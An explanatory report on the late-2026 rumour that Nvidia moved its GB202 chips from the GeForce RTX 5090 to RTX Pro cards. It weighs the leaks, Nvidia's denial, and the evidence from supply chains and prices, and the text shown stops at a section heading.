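# Nvidia's reported shift of GB202 chips from the GeForce RTX 5090 to RTX Pro cards, October 2026

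## How one chip becomes a gaming card or a professional card

Nvidia uses its GB202 chip in its top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, and in several of its RTX Pro professional cards. On 10 October 2026, a leaker who posts as MEGAsizeGPU wrote that all future supplies of GB202 would go to the professional line. Silva, among others, relayed the claim in *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*. Nvidia disputes part of it. In *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*, Lilly (2026) quoted Jeff Fisher, the head of Nvidia's GeForce business, as saying that the company would keep shipping the RTX 5090, though supply was "somewhat constrained".

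The remaining dispute is mostly about quantities that Nvidia does not publish. Understanding it requires knowing how the same chip can end up in a gaming card or a professional card.

### The die and the wafer

A die is a single piece of silicon that carries a whole processor. A factory prints many copies on a thin disc called a wafer, then saws them apart. GB202 is the largest die of Nvidia's Blackwell graphics generation. It has 92.2 billion transistors and an area of 750 square millimetres, equivalent to a square about 27 millimetres on a side, according to Nvidia's architecture paper for the gaming cards, *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025).

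Nvidia owns no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes GB202, using a process called 4N. According to HWCooling's *Blackwell*, an analysis of the generation, 4N is TSMC's N5 process modified for Nvidia, which had already used it for the previous generation. This largely explains the size of the die. GB202's predecessor, AD102, had 76.3 billion transistors in 608.5 square millimetres, almost the same density as GB202, so adding transistors required a larger die.

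The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's large data-centre machines, such as the B200, are different dies that TSMC makes on a more refined process, 4NP, so Nvidia cannot turn a GB202 into a B200. When reporters write that GB202 is going "to AI", they mean workstation and server cards built around the same die as the RTX 5090.

The area a lithography machine can expose at once limits the size of any die. Nvidia nearly reached that limit with GH100, an earlier data-centre die of 814 square millimetres, according to the encyclopedia article *Blackwell (microarchitecture)*. GB202 has 92 per cent of GH100's area.

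A die as large as GB202 uses a lot of wafer area, partly because big rectangles fit badly into a circle. The usual approximation for the number of whole dies per wafer is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter, A is the die's area and the subtracted term accounts for dies lost at the edge. For a standard 300-millimetre wafer, it gives about 70 copies of GB202 and about 153 of GB203, the 378-square-millimetre die in the RTX 5080.

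Defects widen the gap further. They land on a wafer more or less at random, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one. Chipmakers call the share of dies that work the yield. In the simplest model, the chance that a die has no defects is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative rate of one defect per ten square centimetres, about 69 per cent of GB203 dies would be flawless, but only 47 per cent of GB202 dies, which have about twice the area. That works out to roughly 105 flawless GB203 dies per wafer and 33 flawless GB202 dies. Any defect rate above zero would also favour the smaller die.

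### Streaming multiprocessors and binning

If Nvidia could sell only flawless GB202 dies, it would have to throw away more than half of them in that example. It can avoid this because a graphics chip consists largely of one block repeated many times, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, an independent study of the chip, describes the SM as "the closest equivalent to a CPU core on a GPU". Each SM has 128 small arithmetic units, four units for the matrix multiplications that AI programs rely on, one unit for tracing rays of light, and some fast memory of its own. A full GB202 has 192 SMs. A flaw inside one SM usually spoils only that SM, so Nvidia can switch that SM off and still sell the chip.

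Binning means sorting dies by how many of their blocks work and selling each grade in a different product. Suppose ten dies test with 192, 190, 189, 188, 184, 181, 176, 173, 171 and 158 working SMs, and the maker sells one card with 188 active SMs and another with 170, the actual counts for the RTX Pro 6000 and the RTX 5090.

| Working SMs | Dies out of ten | Usable in a 188-SM card | Usable in a 170-SM card |
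|---|---|---|---|
| 188 to 192 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 170 to 187 | 5 | no | yes |
| below 170 | 1 | no | no |

The maker can use a die from this table in a lower grade of card than it qualifies for, but not in a higher one. It can put the die with 190 working SMs into the gaming card by switching off 20 of them, and it has reason to do so whenever it has more qualifying dies than orders for the professional card. The die with 173 working SMs can't go into the professional card, which needs 188. So if the maker puts every die it can into the professional card, the gaming card loses four dies and still gets five.

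That limit disappears if the professional range also includes a card with a low SM count. The RTX Pro 5500 has 170 active SMs, as many as the RTX 5090, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. With such a card in the example, all nine usable dies can go to professionals.

Sorting depends on more than the number of working SMs. Nvidia groups the SMs into twelve clusters of sixteen, and the RTX 5090 has eleven active clusters and 96 of the chip's 128 megabytes of shared cache, so the location of a flaw on the die also matters. Dies also differ in the clock speed they can reach and the power they draw. An inactive SM in a finished card may still work, so nobody can calculate GB202's yield from the 22 inactive SMs in an RTX 5090.

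### Why the memory matters as much as the die

Graphics memory sits in separate chips around the die and holds the data the processor is working on, which in a game means textures, shapes and the image being drawn. All the cards discussed here use GDDR7 memory. GB202 connects to it over 512 data lines (a 512-bit connection), and in the RTX 5090 each line carries 28 gigabits a second. The total is 1,792 gigabytes a second (512 × 28 ÷ 8 bits per byte), the figure Nvidia quotes for the card.

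AI programs need far more of this memory than games do. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and the chip has to read all or a large part of them to generate each word or each step of an image. If the parameters do not fit in graphics memory, the chip has to get some of them from the computer's main memory over a much slower link.

Nvidia's example is FLUX.dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. The model takes up over 23GB of memory with its parameters in a 16-bit format, so among the cards Nvidia discusses, it runs only on the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the professional line. It takes less than 10GB in a 4-bit format that Blackwell chips handle directly. Language models can be much bigger. One with 70 billion parameters needs 140GB at 16 bits and 35GB at 4 bits, not counting memory for the text it is working on.

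The RTX 5090 has 32GB of memory. The RTX Pro 6000 has 96GB with the same bandwidth, 1,792 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia's companion paper on the professional cards. A 35GB model therefore fits on a single RTX Pro 6000 but not on a single RTX 5090. One RTX Pro 6000 also uses as much GDDR7 as three RTX 5090s, so Nvidia needs three times as much memory for each die it moves from the gaming card to the professional one.

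### Two lines of cards

GeForce is Nvidia's consumer line. Its buyers are mainly gamers, along with streamers, artists and a growing number of people who run AI models on their own PCs. RTX Pro is the line for workstations and servers, and its traditional buyers are architects, engineers, designers and visual-effects studios. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says AI is expanding the market for these cards because more businesses want to run AI applications on their own premises with their own data. The two groups of buyers therefore overlap most in AI.

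The drivers, the software a computer uses to operate the card, also differ. Nvidia times GeForce driver releases to coincide with new games. For professional cards, it works with the makers of design and engineering programs to tune those programs for its chips, and it supports each driver version for longer. Professional cards can also split one GB202 into as many as four isolated parts, so that several people or programs can share a card without slowing one another down. On an RTX Pro 6000 split four ways, each part has its own 24GB of memory.

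Buyers mostly get GeForce cards from ordinary shops, where anyone can check prices and stock. RTX Pro cards more often come inside a finished workstation or server, or through specialist distributors. If Nvidia moves dies from GeForce to RTX Pro, outsiders can notice a drop in the supply of gaming cards much more easily than they can count the extra professional cards.

### From wafer to shop

Nvidia hires other companies for every stage of manufacture. According to Nvidia's annual report, TSMC and Samsung make its wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory; and contractors including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package its products.

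Production of either card starts with a wafer order, which Nvidia places well in advance. In periods of growth, it may place orders it cannot cancel, or pay premiums and deposits to secure capacity. The order roughly sets how many GB202 dies Nvidia will have. Nvidia can decide later how to split them between gaming and professional cards, because the pattern on the wafer is the same for both.

The split begins when the chips are tested. Nvidia sets the grades, and it can get more professional cards from the same wafers by no longer switching off good SMs to fill gaming orders. Launching a professional card with a lower SM count makes many more dies usable in professional cards. The launch is public, but Nvidia doesn't need to mention GeForce in it.

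For a GeForce card, Nvidia next sells the die and the matching memory together, as a kit, to a board partner, a company such as Asus or MSI that builds and sells graphics cards around Nvidia's chips. This is probably the easiest stage at which to change the split between gaming and professional cards, because Nvidia can offer fewer kits for the coming month, or none, and only its partners need to know. TweakPC's *Das Ende der Geforce RTX 5090* (2026), a German news item of 27 October, cites an unnamed board partner as saying that card makers could order neither GB202 nor the 32GB of GDDR7 for new RTX 5090s. This single anonymous account does not show where the chips went instead.

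The board partner adds a circuit board, power circuitry and a cooler, and sells the finished card under its own brand. It buys many of those parts from other firms, so a cut in kits soon affects companies that don't handle Nvidia's chips. Schilling reported in *GeForce RTX 5090* that such suppliers were expecting fewer orders. Nvidia also sells its own RTX 5090, the Founders Edition, and can decide how many dies to keep for it.

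Finally, the finished card goes to distributors and shops, where Nvidia has little control over who buys it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) appeared in September, weeks before the leak. If its headline is right, many GeForce cards never reach a gaming PC, and shops could run out of them even if Nvidia had not shifted any chips to professional cards.

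Nvidia can do all of this without discontinuing anything. Discontinuation, also called end of life, is the formal end of a product. Reallocation means sending a larger share of the same dies to another product, and the first product can stay officially on sale. Fisher denied a discontinuation, and his denial would still be true even if Nvidia had cut RTX 5090 kits to very few. The board partners' evidence is also inconclusive, because a company that receives no kits cannot tell from that alone whether Nvidia has moved the dies to RTX Pro, lacks the memory to go with them, or has ordered fewer wafers.

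Nvidia's accounts are unlikely to settle the matter, because their revenue totals are too broad to show how many GB202 dies went into each type of card. The annual report's Graphics segment combines GeForce with the RTX cards for workstations. With its results for the following quarter, Nvidia (2026) announced a change to two reporting platforms, Data Center and Edge Computing.

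## What the leakers, Nvidia and outside observers say happened

By mid-November 2026, there were three accounts of what had happened to the RTX 5090. Two leakers reported that Nvidia was ending the card and keeping its GB202 chips for the RTX Pro line. Nvidia replied that it had not ended the card and would keep shipping it. Some journalists thought both accounts could be nearly right, because Nvidia could leave the RTX 5090 officially on sale while using almost all of the GB202 chips in other products.

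### The two posts of 10 October

The leaks were two posts on X. The account hongxing2020 shared what it described as a factory notice, without naming the factory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* translates it: "Nvidia will no longer manufacture any RTX 5090 models, including the D variants." The D variants are for the Chinese market. According to the notice, the best GeForce card would now be an RTX 5080 with 24GB of memory, and Nvidia would discontinue the existing 16GB RTX 5080.

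MEGAsizeGPU (@Zed__Wang on X) wrote, "All future GB202 supplies are RTX Pro exclusive." Lilly (2026) quoted the sentence the same day in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*.

The notice concerns finished cards and gives no reason for stopping them, while MEGAsizeGPU's claim is about the chips and where they will go. A factory that builds graphics cards would learn early that its RTX 5090 orders had stopped, but it would have no particular way of knowing what Nvidia was doing with the dies. Someone with a contact closer to Nvidia's chip sales might know. On the most favourable reading, then, the two sources saw the same decision from different points in the supply chain. That decision would be understandable, since Nvidia charges far more for a professional card than for a gaming card with the same die.

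MEGAsizeGPU's post adds to the evidence only if its source was separate from hongxing2020's. Suppose, for illustration, that each leaker passes on a false story one time in four. With separate sources, both would be wrong only one time in sixteen. If MEGAsizeGPU was relying on hongxing2020's notice, the figure would stay at one in four.

The times of the posts are compatible with copying. The post by hongxing2020 went up at 04:44 UTC on 10 October and MEGAsizeGPU's at 07:08, two hours and 24 minutes later, so MEGAsizeGPU had time to read the notice first. These times come from the identification numbers of the two posts, which Silva linked to. Dropping the last 22 binary digits of an X post's number leaves its time of posting, counted in milliseconds from a fixed moment in November 2010. MEGAsizeGPU could also have inferred the RTX Pro claim from the notice, since anyone who believed that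 the RTX 5090 was ending could work out where its chips would go.

None of this proves copying. MEGAsizeGPU has made claims about Nvidia's chip supply before and may well have their own contact. But nothing shows that the sources were separate either, so it is safer to count the two posts as one piece of evidence.

### What the news sites added

HotHardware published Lilly's article at 13:11 UTC, less than nine hours after the first post, and Tom's Hardware followed the same day. KitGuru's article, by Silva, credits Wccftech, another hardware news site. Wccftech had combined the two posts into a single story, in which the RTX 5090 would end and gamers would get a 24GB RTX 5080. HotHardware, KitGuru and Tom's Hardware cite no sources of their own for the claim. All four sites' coverage went back to the same two posts, but a reader who saw the story on each of them could easily have thought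 it was well supported.

The claim also changed as it spread. MEGAsizeGPU had written "all", but Lilly wrote that Nvidia was preparing to "wind down allocations" for the RTX 5090, which suggests a gradual reduction. Lilly compared this to Micron, a memory maker that closed its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply data centres. Micron's decision shows that a supplier may well drop consumers for AI customers. But Micron announced its exit and an executive publicly explained it, while Nvidia has announced no such change.

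Silva wrote that the chips would go to the RTX Pro 6000, 5500 and 5000. The sentence HotHardware quoted from MEGAsizeGPU lists no models, so the list looks like Silva's own addition, though a reasonable one. Silva was also the most doubtful of the three writers, and pointed out that most rumoured updates to Nvidia's current range had so far not happened.

Tom's Hardware called the factory notice an unverified claim but also wrote that MEGAsizeGPU had "confirmed" it, a strong word for a second anonymous post. It also broadened the chips' destination from "RTX Pro" to data center and professional graphics cards. This is accurate in the sense that the RTX Pro line includes server cards, but many readers will take the headline's phrase, "AI data center" GPUs, to mean products such as the B200, which use different dies.

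A week later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* described the rumour as an end to RTX 5090 production, probably to free manufacturing capacity for more AI accelerators. This was even further from MEGAsizeGPU's claim that Nvidia would keep getting GB202 dies and put them all in professional cards. If Nvidia gave up GB202 wafers to make other chips, it would have fewer GB202 dies for every product, including RTX Pro cards.

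### The 24GB RTX 5080 and the leakers' record

The factory notice also contained a prediction that Nvidia would replace the RTX 5080's eight 2GB memory chips with 3GB chips, a simple change that would give the card 24GB in total. This prediction is easier for outsiders to check because a new card needs a public launch.

On 30 October, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas* (Lilly, 2026) seemed to support the prediction. It reported that the 24GB model might take over in January 2027, around the CES trade show, as stocks of the 16GB card ran out. Its source was a post at an affiliate of Board Channels, a Chinese forum for people in the PC supply chain. Three days later, *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock* (Lilly, 2026) reported that board partners had received neither design materials nor test kits for the card, without which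 they could hardly have prepared their own versions for January.

On 11 November the story reversed. Lilly (2026) wrote in *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* that Nvidia had reportedly scrapped the 24GB card because GDDR7 memory had become too expensive, and was reactivating the 16GB model. Schilling reported the same in German in *Ein Hin und Her* (roughly "back and forth").

If the November reports are right, the notice was wrong about both versions of the RTX 5080. Whether that undermines its claim about the RTX 5090, and by how much, depends on why it was wrong. Somebody may have invented or garbled the notice, in which case its other claims deserve little trust. Or it may have described a real plan that Nvidia later dropped. The reported "reactivation" of the 16GB card fits that explanation better, since Nvidia would only need to reactivate a card it had begun to wind down. The notice would then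 be decent evidence of Nvidia's plans in early October, but poor evidence of what it did later.

Plans for the RTX 5090 could have changed too. According to the notice, the 24GB RTX 5080 was to replace it at the top of the GeForce range. Without that card, ending the RTX 5090 would leave gamers with at most a 16GB card, half the memory of the current flagship. Nvidia would then have more reason to keep making the RTX 5090, at least in small numbers.

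The cancellation is also a rumour. Between 30 October and 11 November, reports about this card went from an early launch to a delay to a cancellation, and Nvidia had announced none of it. Reports of the cancellation don't prove that the leakers were wrong, because they come from the same sort of source.

If the RTX 5080 claim was wrong, the error was hongxing2020's, since MEGAsizeGPU's quoted sentence does not mention that card. If MEGAsizeGPU had a separate source, the RTX Pro claim could still be right even if the notice was wrong, but the notice would no longer corroborate it. If MEGAsizeGPU relied on the notice, the claim is as doubtful as the notice.

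MEGAsizeGPU's earlier record is hard to judge. In early 2025, the leaker predicted a flood of RTX 5090 cards within a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090 supplies to be 'stupidly high' next month*. The explanation was that demand for GB200, a data-centre product, had fallen short of Nvidia's projections, and that production was moving to GB202. The prediction gave no figure beyond "stupidly high", so nobody can say exactly what would have fulfilled it. The explanation is also hard to take literally, because a wafer already patterned for data-centre dies cannot yield GB202 dies. Nvidia could have changed its later orders, but a wafer typically spends a few months in the factory, so this was unlikely to produce a flood of cards within one month.

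The leaker's other documented claim, in HWCooling's *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%*, was that Nvidia had reduced its supply of chips to card makers by 15 to 20 per cent. HWCooling called MEGAsizeGPU "fairly reliable", and Tom's Hardware has used the word "renowned", but neither site lists which of the leaker's claims proved right or wrong. Both earlier claims were about how many chips Nvidia was supplying. Nvidia does not publish that number, so a leaker who specialises in supply can build a reputation that others largely can't check. Even less is documented about hongxing2020's reliability. Tom's Hardware wrote only that the account tends to have insights into the graphics card market.

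### What Jeff Fisher denied

On 16 October Jeff Fisher was in Taipei for a party to mark the first sales of PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip. Reporters asked him about a rumour that the RTX 5090 was about to reach end of life and that production would stop. He said this was not true, that Nvidia would keep shipping the card, and that it remained a "super important part" of the range. The fuller of two Taiwanese accounts is the Central News Agency's (中央社) *傳旗艦顯卡RTX 5090停產 輝達高層駁斥：將持續供貨* (2026), which also gives the quoted phrase in English.

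The remark about variants comes from *NVIDIA：GeForce RTX 5090沒有停產，會繼續出貨*, a report by 羽神翼 (2026) for the gaming site 4Gamers. According to the report, Fisher conceded that the supply chain was a little constrained and said Nvidia was doing everything it could to get products to market. He added that the RTX 5090 had other variants, but that its production had definitely not stopped.

There is a good case for believing him. He is a named senior executive who answered a direct question on the record, while an anonymous leaker risks little by being wrong. Both reports use the Chinese word 停產, which literally means to stop production, so as reported he was denying a halt in production as well as a formal discontinuation. He also offered another explanation for the scarcity, telling reporters, according to 中央社, that supply limits were affecting the whole world and not only Nvidia. If that accounts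 for the shortage, Nvidia need not have moved any dies to professional cards. *英伟达否认RTX 5090停产传闻，承认供应链产能受限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), notes that a card can be hard to find in shops without having been formally discontinued.

Fisher also argued that Nvidia owes its position to gaming, because GeForce led to CUDA, the company's system for running general computing tasks on graphics chips, and CUDA made the AI market possible. This is a fair summary of why gaming has mattered to Nvidia, but it doesn't commit the company to any particular number of RTX 5090s.

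The reports cannot support a close reading of Fisher's words, although TechRadar called his response "carefully worded". He was speaking at the edge of a party, very likely in English. Taiwanese reporters translated his answer into Chinese, and others then translated it back into English, so small differences between versions may come from the translators.

"Variants" is the best example. 羽神翼's text includes a bracketed addition: "the RTX 5090('s chip) has other variants". With the addition, Fisher was acknowledging that GB202 goes into other products, which would include RTX Pro cards, but without it he might have meant only the D versions for China. The English translation by the X account Uniko's Hardware, which Lilly quoted, keeps the reference to the chip, and TechRadar's quotation omits it. If Fisher did mean the chip, this is the closest anyone at Nvidia has come to publicly addressing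 reallocation, though the remark doesn't indicate how the chips are divided between products.

Fisher's comment on supply changed in the same way. The 4Gamers text has "supply chain (capacity)", again with a bracketed addition. IT之家's version omits the brackets, so Fisher appears to admit that supply-chain capacity is limited. He may have meant memory, or supply in general, but a reader of that version might conclude that he meant chip factories.

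English-language sites drew opposite conclusions from the interview. Lilly wrote on 19 October that Fisher had settled the matter, and that manufacturing and shipments to partners were continuing. Neither Taiwanese report mentions partners, which matters because Nvidia could keep shipping its own Founders Edition while giving board partners no kits. In a summary of the article, Lilly also blamed the tight supply partly on allocations to AI, an explanation that Fisher does not give in the Taiwanese reports. So Lilly accepted the denial but seems to have assumed that some reallocation was going on.

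Tom's Hardware, by contrast, referred to a "purported" interview and noted that it and many other sites had asked Nvidia for official comment without success. There is little reason to doubt that the interview took place, since the Central News Agency's own reporter photographed Fisher at the event. But when Tom's Hardware wrote this on 17 October, Nvidia's denial consisted only of a few spoken remarks, with no written statement.

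### A card that survives in name

Four days before Fisher spoke, Darren Allan of TechRadar predicted that Nvidia would not announce an end to the RTX 5090 but would allocate so few chips to it that "stock will effectively dwindle to next to nothing". TechRadar returned to the idea on 12 November, arguing that denying the card's discontinuation is not the same as denying that chips were reallocated.

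A little arithmetic makes the distinction clearer. Let G be the number of GB202 dies that Nvidia gets in a month, and s the share that goes to GeForce. Nvidia can then make at most s × G gaming cards, and the rest of the dies, (1 − s) × G, are available for RTX Pro. A discontinuation sets s to zero, officially and for good. A reallocation lowers s to some smaller number, with no need for an announcement. A chip shortage lowers G. The figures here are invented:

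| | Dies a month (G) | GeForce share (s) | RTX 5090s | RTX Pro cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| After a reallocation | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| After a chip shortage | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |

A gamer sees the same 20 cards whether the cause is a reallocation or a shortage. The leakers made a claim about s. Fisher discussed whether the card still exists and whether supply is tight, but gave no value for s. A memory shortage would affect gaming cards in much the same way as a die shortage, though it might leave some dies unused.

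The idea that the card survives in name is quite plausible. Allan predicted it before the denial, so it wasn't invented afterwards to rescue the leak. It is also consistent with Fisher having told the truth, and it suits Nvidia's interests. Formally discontinuing its best gaming card would bring bad publicity and be awkward to reverse, while a small allocation commits the company to nothing and can grow again if demand for professional cards weakens.

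Nvidia gave a similar answer earlier in 2026, after Wccftech relayed a report from the reviewers Hardware Unboxed that Nvidia had ended supply of another gaming card, the RTX 5070 Ti, and that Asus could no longer order it. Nvidia told Wccftech that it continued "to ship all GeForce SKUs", meaning all models. As with the RTX 5090, Nvidia addressed whether the card was still shipping, while the complaint was about limited availability. But in the earlier case it also blamed constrained memory supply. A company with an ordinary shortage could give the same answer, so the precedent does not favour reallocation over shortage.

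The evidence that the chips have gone to RTX Pro cards is weaker than TechRadar's article suggests. The article says "Proof continued to pile on" after Fisher's denial, but it then cites only an unnamed board partner who told the German overclocker der8auer that it could not order kits. TweakPC's headline announcing the end of the RTX 5090 is apparently based on the same account. The claim that the dies went to RTX Pro cards still depends on MEGAsizeGPU's sentence and Nvidia's commercial motive.

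### Which statements can be true together

According to the factory notice, Nvidia will manufacture no more RTX 5090s of any kind, which would mean production has stopped or is about to stop. Fisher told reporters it had not stopped. Unless Nvidia changed its mind between 10 and 16 October, either the notice or his denial is wrong.

MEGAsizeGPU's sentence is easier to reconcile with the denial, at least for a while. If all future GB202 dies go to RTX Pro, Nvidia and its partners can still ship RTX 5090s from the dies and finished cards they already hold. MEGAsizeGPU gave no date for "future", and nobody outside the supply chain knows how large those stocks are. Once they run out, continued shipments would prove the leaker wrong. A claim that "nearly all" future dies go to RTX Pro would not conflict with the denial even then. The remaining dispute is over whether there will be no new RTX 5090s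 or very few, which makes little difference to someone trying to buy one.

Fisher's own statements can all be true whether or not Nvidia has moved a large share of its GB202 dies to professional cards. The competing accounts do lead to different expectations, though:

| | The leaks are literally right | There is a general shortage and no reallocation | The card survives in name |
|---|---|---|---|
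| Official status of the RTX 5090 | Nvidia eventually confirms an end | Still on sale | Still on sale |
| New kits for board partners | None after existing commitments | Fewer, but they keep coming | Very few or none, with no end-of-life notice |
| RTX 5090s in shops | Sell out and do not return | Return in batches, more often as the shortage eases | Return rarely, even when parts are easier to get |
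| Output of RTX Pro cards with GB202 | Rises | Falls or stalls too | Rises, or holds up much better than the RTX 5090 |

Empty shelves in October and November are consistent with every account. A single delivery of new cards would be too, unless the dies in it were shown to be new. Regular deliveries to several board partners over some months would be much harder to reconcile with the leaks, and would count against the idea that the card survives only in name. The output of RTX Pro cards is the best test of whether the dies have moved, because a reallocation should increase it and a chip shortage should not. Fisher's promise to keep shipping is the hardest claim to test, since he gave no quantity and a few hundred cards a month would fulfil it.

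## What board partners, shops and prices show about RTX 5090 supply

Nvidia has probably cut the supply of RTX 5090 parts to at least some board partners. It is much less clear whether Nvidia has stopped production, and at least one big American shop had plenty of models in stock in mid-November.

Most of the public evidence is about prices, which rise when fewer cards reach the market but also when demand grows. Prices alone therefore can't show whether supply was cut without a count of how many cards Nvidia's partners are making. The closest thing to that count comes from companies that buy Nvidia's chips or make parts to go with them.

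### Orders for kits and coolers

Around 26 October, der8auer (Roman Hartung) released a video about what his contacts at hardware companies had told him, including the board partner that could no longer order RTX 5090 kits. *GeForce RTX 5090: Nvidia lehnt offenbar neue Bestellungen ab* (Schräer, 2026) reports that Nvidia had not sent that company an end-of-life notice and that it was unclear whether orders would reopen.

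The company could not place a backorder either. According to Olšan's *Podle Nvidie GeForce RTX 5090 není zrušená*, kits had run out several times before, when production fell behind demand, but Nvidia had let its partners order from future batches and wait. This time it was reportedly refusing such orders.

Nvidia's refusal to take orders for kits is the best evidence that supply has fallen. If Nvidia were making as many kits as before and AI companies were buying up the finished cards, board partners would still be getting their kits. A supplier that expects more stock in a few months also has little reason to turn away orders for it. However, Nvidia may be refusing because it doesn't know what the memory in the kit will cost by then and doesn't want to commit to a price. The refusal is therefore consistent with a halt, a cut or a pause over pricing, but a surge in demand would not explain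 it on its own.

The partner's account is less clear on whether Nvidia has halted supply or only reduced it. Chip companies commonly warn customers before ending a product so they can place a last order. The lack of a notice is therefore weak evidence against a permanent end, although Olšan suspects that Nvidia may just be delaying the bad news. Schräer points out that Nvidia could be refusing some partners while still supplying others. It is also unclear how many companies are behind the claim. Olšan writes as if several partners had told Hartung the same thing, while Schräer and TweakPC mention only one.

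Hartung also spoke to a company that makes coolers for graphics cards. Two of its customers forecast far smaller orders of RTX 5090 coolers for the first quarter of 2027 than for the third quarter of 2026. The company had no orders for the second quarter of 2027.

Every card needs a cooler, so these forecasts are a reasonable guide to how many cards the two customers plan to build. A surge in demand would not lead them to plan for fewer. Their first-quarter forecasts were lower but not zero, so both apparently still expected to build some RTX 5090s that quarter, perhaps from kits they already had.

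The lack of orders for the second quarter, which was still five months away, means little unless this supplier normally has orders that far ahead. The supplier thought Nvidia might have cut off only some card makers, or might be keeping the remaining chips for its own Founders Edition.

If only one partner spoke to Hartung, the account covers at most three card makers, or two if that partner is also one of the cooler company's customers. Schilling's report for Hardwareluxx makes the same two claims as the video, that board partners could not order and that suppliers expected fewer orders, and probably relies on the same evidence.

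One small sign to the contrary came on 20 October, ten days after the leak, when TweakPC reported that the board partner Galax was launching a new luxury RTX 5090 decorated with crystals. The launch suggests only that Galax had some GB202 dies left, because a card like this needs few of them and Galax could have bought them months earlier.

### Stock and prices in the shops

The prices in the table below are not strictly comparable. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* gives the American price of a standard card. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) gives the cheapest German offer on Geizhals, a price-comparison site, and Westphal's *GeForce RTX 5090 lebt* (2026) gives a typical price in euros. The other prices are each from a single American shop. Two of these are the November figures, which come from TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears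 from Lenovo and HP* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Nvidia's list price at launch was $1,999, or €2,099.

| Date in 2026 | Offer | Price | Multiple of list price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of September | Standard card, US | $5,090 | 2.5 | TechSpot |
| 11 September | Cheapest in Germany | over €5,200 | 2.5 | TweakTown |
| 10 October | Cheapest in stock at Best Buy | $8,044.99 | 4.0 | Lilly |
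| 17 October | Amazon | $8,500 | 4.3 | Tom's Hardware |
| 19 October | Typical price in euros | over €7,000 | 3.3 | Westphal |
| 8 November | Asus card on Amazon | $7,679.80 | 3.8 | TechRadar |
| 15 November | Cheapest at Newegg | $6,599 | 3.3 | Tom's Hardware |

By the start of September, the US price was already about $3,100 above list, just under half of the rise to mid-October. The shortage also began before the leak. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported in September that resellers were asking as much as $9,500. A decision that Nvidia took in October could not have emptied shops in September, so either Nvidia had begun to reduce supply earlier, or something else was pushing prices up, such as AI demand or the cost of memory.

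The leak probably had little effect on the October prices. Lilly checked Best Buy on the morning of 10 October, within hours of the first post. The Founders Edition and nearly every partner model had already sold out, and the four models still in stock cost between $8,044.99 and more than $9,000. Panic buying is unlikely to have caused both the shortage and those prices so quickly.

A week later, Tom's Hardware found that the RTX 5090 was missing from Nvidia's online store and that several retailers had removed their listings. Shops that expect more stock often leave the page up and mark the card as sold out, so a removed listing suggests that the shop doesn't expect more soon. That points to reduced supply more than to a surge in demand, but it doesn't show whether deliveries have stopped or are just far apart.

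Nvidia's store is the most interesting case because Nvidia knows its own plans. Olšan argues that the card's absence there is evidence against the cooler maker's idea that Nvidia is saving chips for the Founders Edition. It is evidence, but not decisive, because Nvidia also sells the Founders Edition through retailers such as Best Buy.

By 8 November Lenovo and HP had no readily available RTX 5090 desktops, according to TechRadar. Large PC makers generally get their cards through supply contracts, so AI companies buying up retail cards would not affect them directly. Their shortage therefore makes a cut in supply somewhat more likely. But as single cards became scarce, people may have bought whole PCs to get one, which would have emptied Lenovo's and HP's stock even if their deliveries had not changed.

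The evidence from laptops is harder to use. In late October, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 stock is looking shakier by the day* quoted a laptop maker on a "combination of massive price increases and extremely limited supply". Nvidia also sells a laptop chip called the RTX 5090, which uses the smaller GB203 die. If the laptop maker meant that chip, the quote would be evidence of a wider shortage, not of GB202 dies moving to professional cards.

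On 15 November Tom's Hardware found 21 RTX 5090 models available at Newegg, a large American online shop. Newegg itself was selling and shipping 11 of them. The cheapest cost $6,599, about 18 per cent less than the cheapest at Best Buy five weeks earlier.

More stock at a lower price would be surprising a few weeks after a complete halt, unless buyers had lost interest or someone had been holding many cards. Both are possible, since few gamers will pay $8,000 for a graphics card, and sellers who had kept cards back hoping for even higher prices could have decided to sell before Christmas. The count is also of models, so Newegg could have had thousands of cards or only a few dozen.

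The delivery is therefore only weak evidence against a complete halt, unless its dies were new. A buyer could check by removing the cooler and reading the code printed on the chip, which normally gives the year and week of packaging. A code later than mid-October would show that at least some new GB202 chips were still going into gaming cards.

The Newegg delivery did not lead to a general fall in prices. Two days later, James (2026) wrote in *Whether it's Black Friday or a CEO scandal* that Nvidia's graphics cards were not getting cheaper. At the end of November, TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* included the RTX 5090 among the cards on sale, while Tom's Hardware's *Best Cyber Monday 2026 gaming GPU deals* still described a "GPU shortage". Publishers earn commission from shopping guides and have a strong incentive to name the most famous card, so the guides are poor evidence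 of how many shops had it. At most, they suggest that the RTX 5090 was still being sold seven weeks after the leak.

### Gaming cards in AI servers

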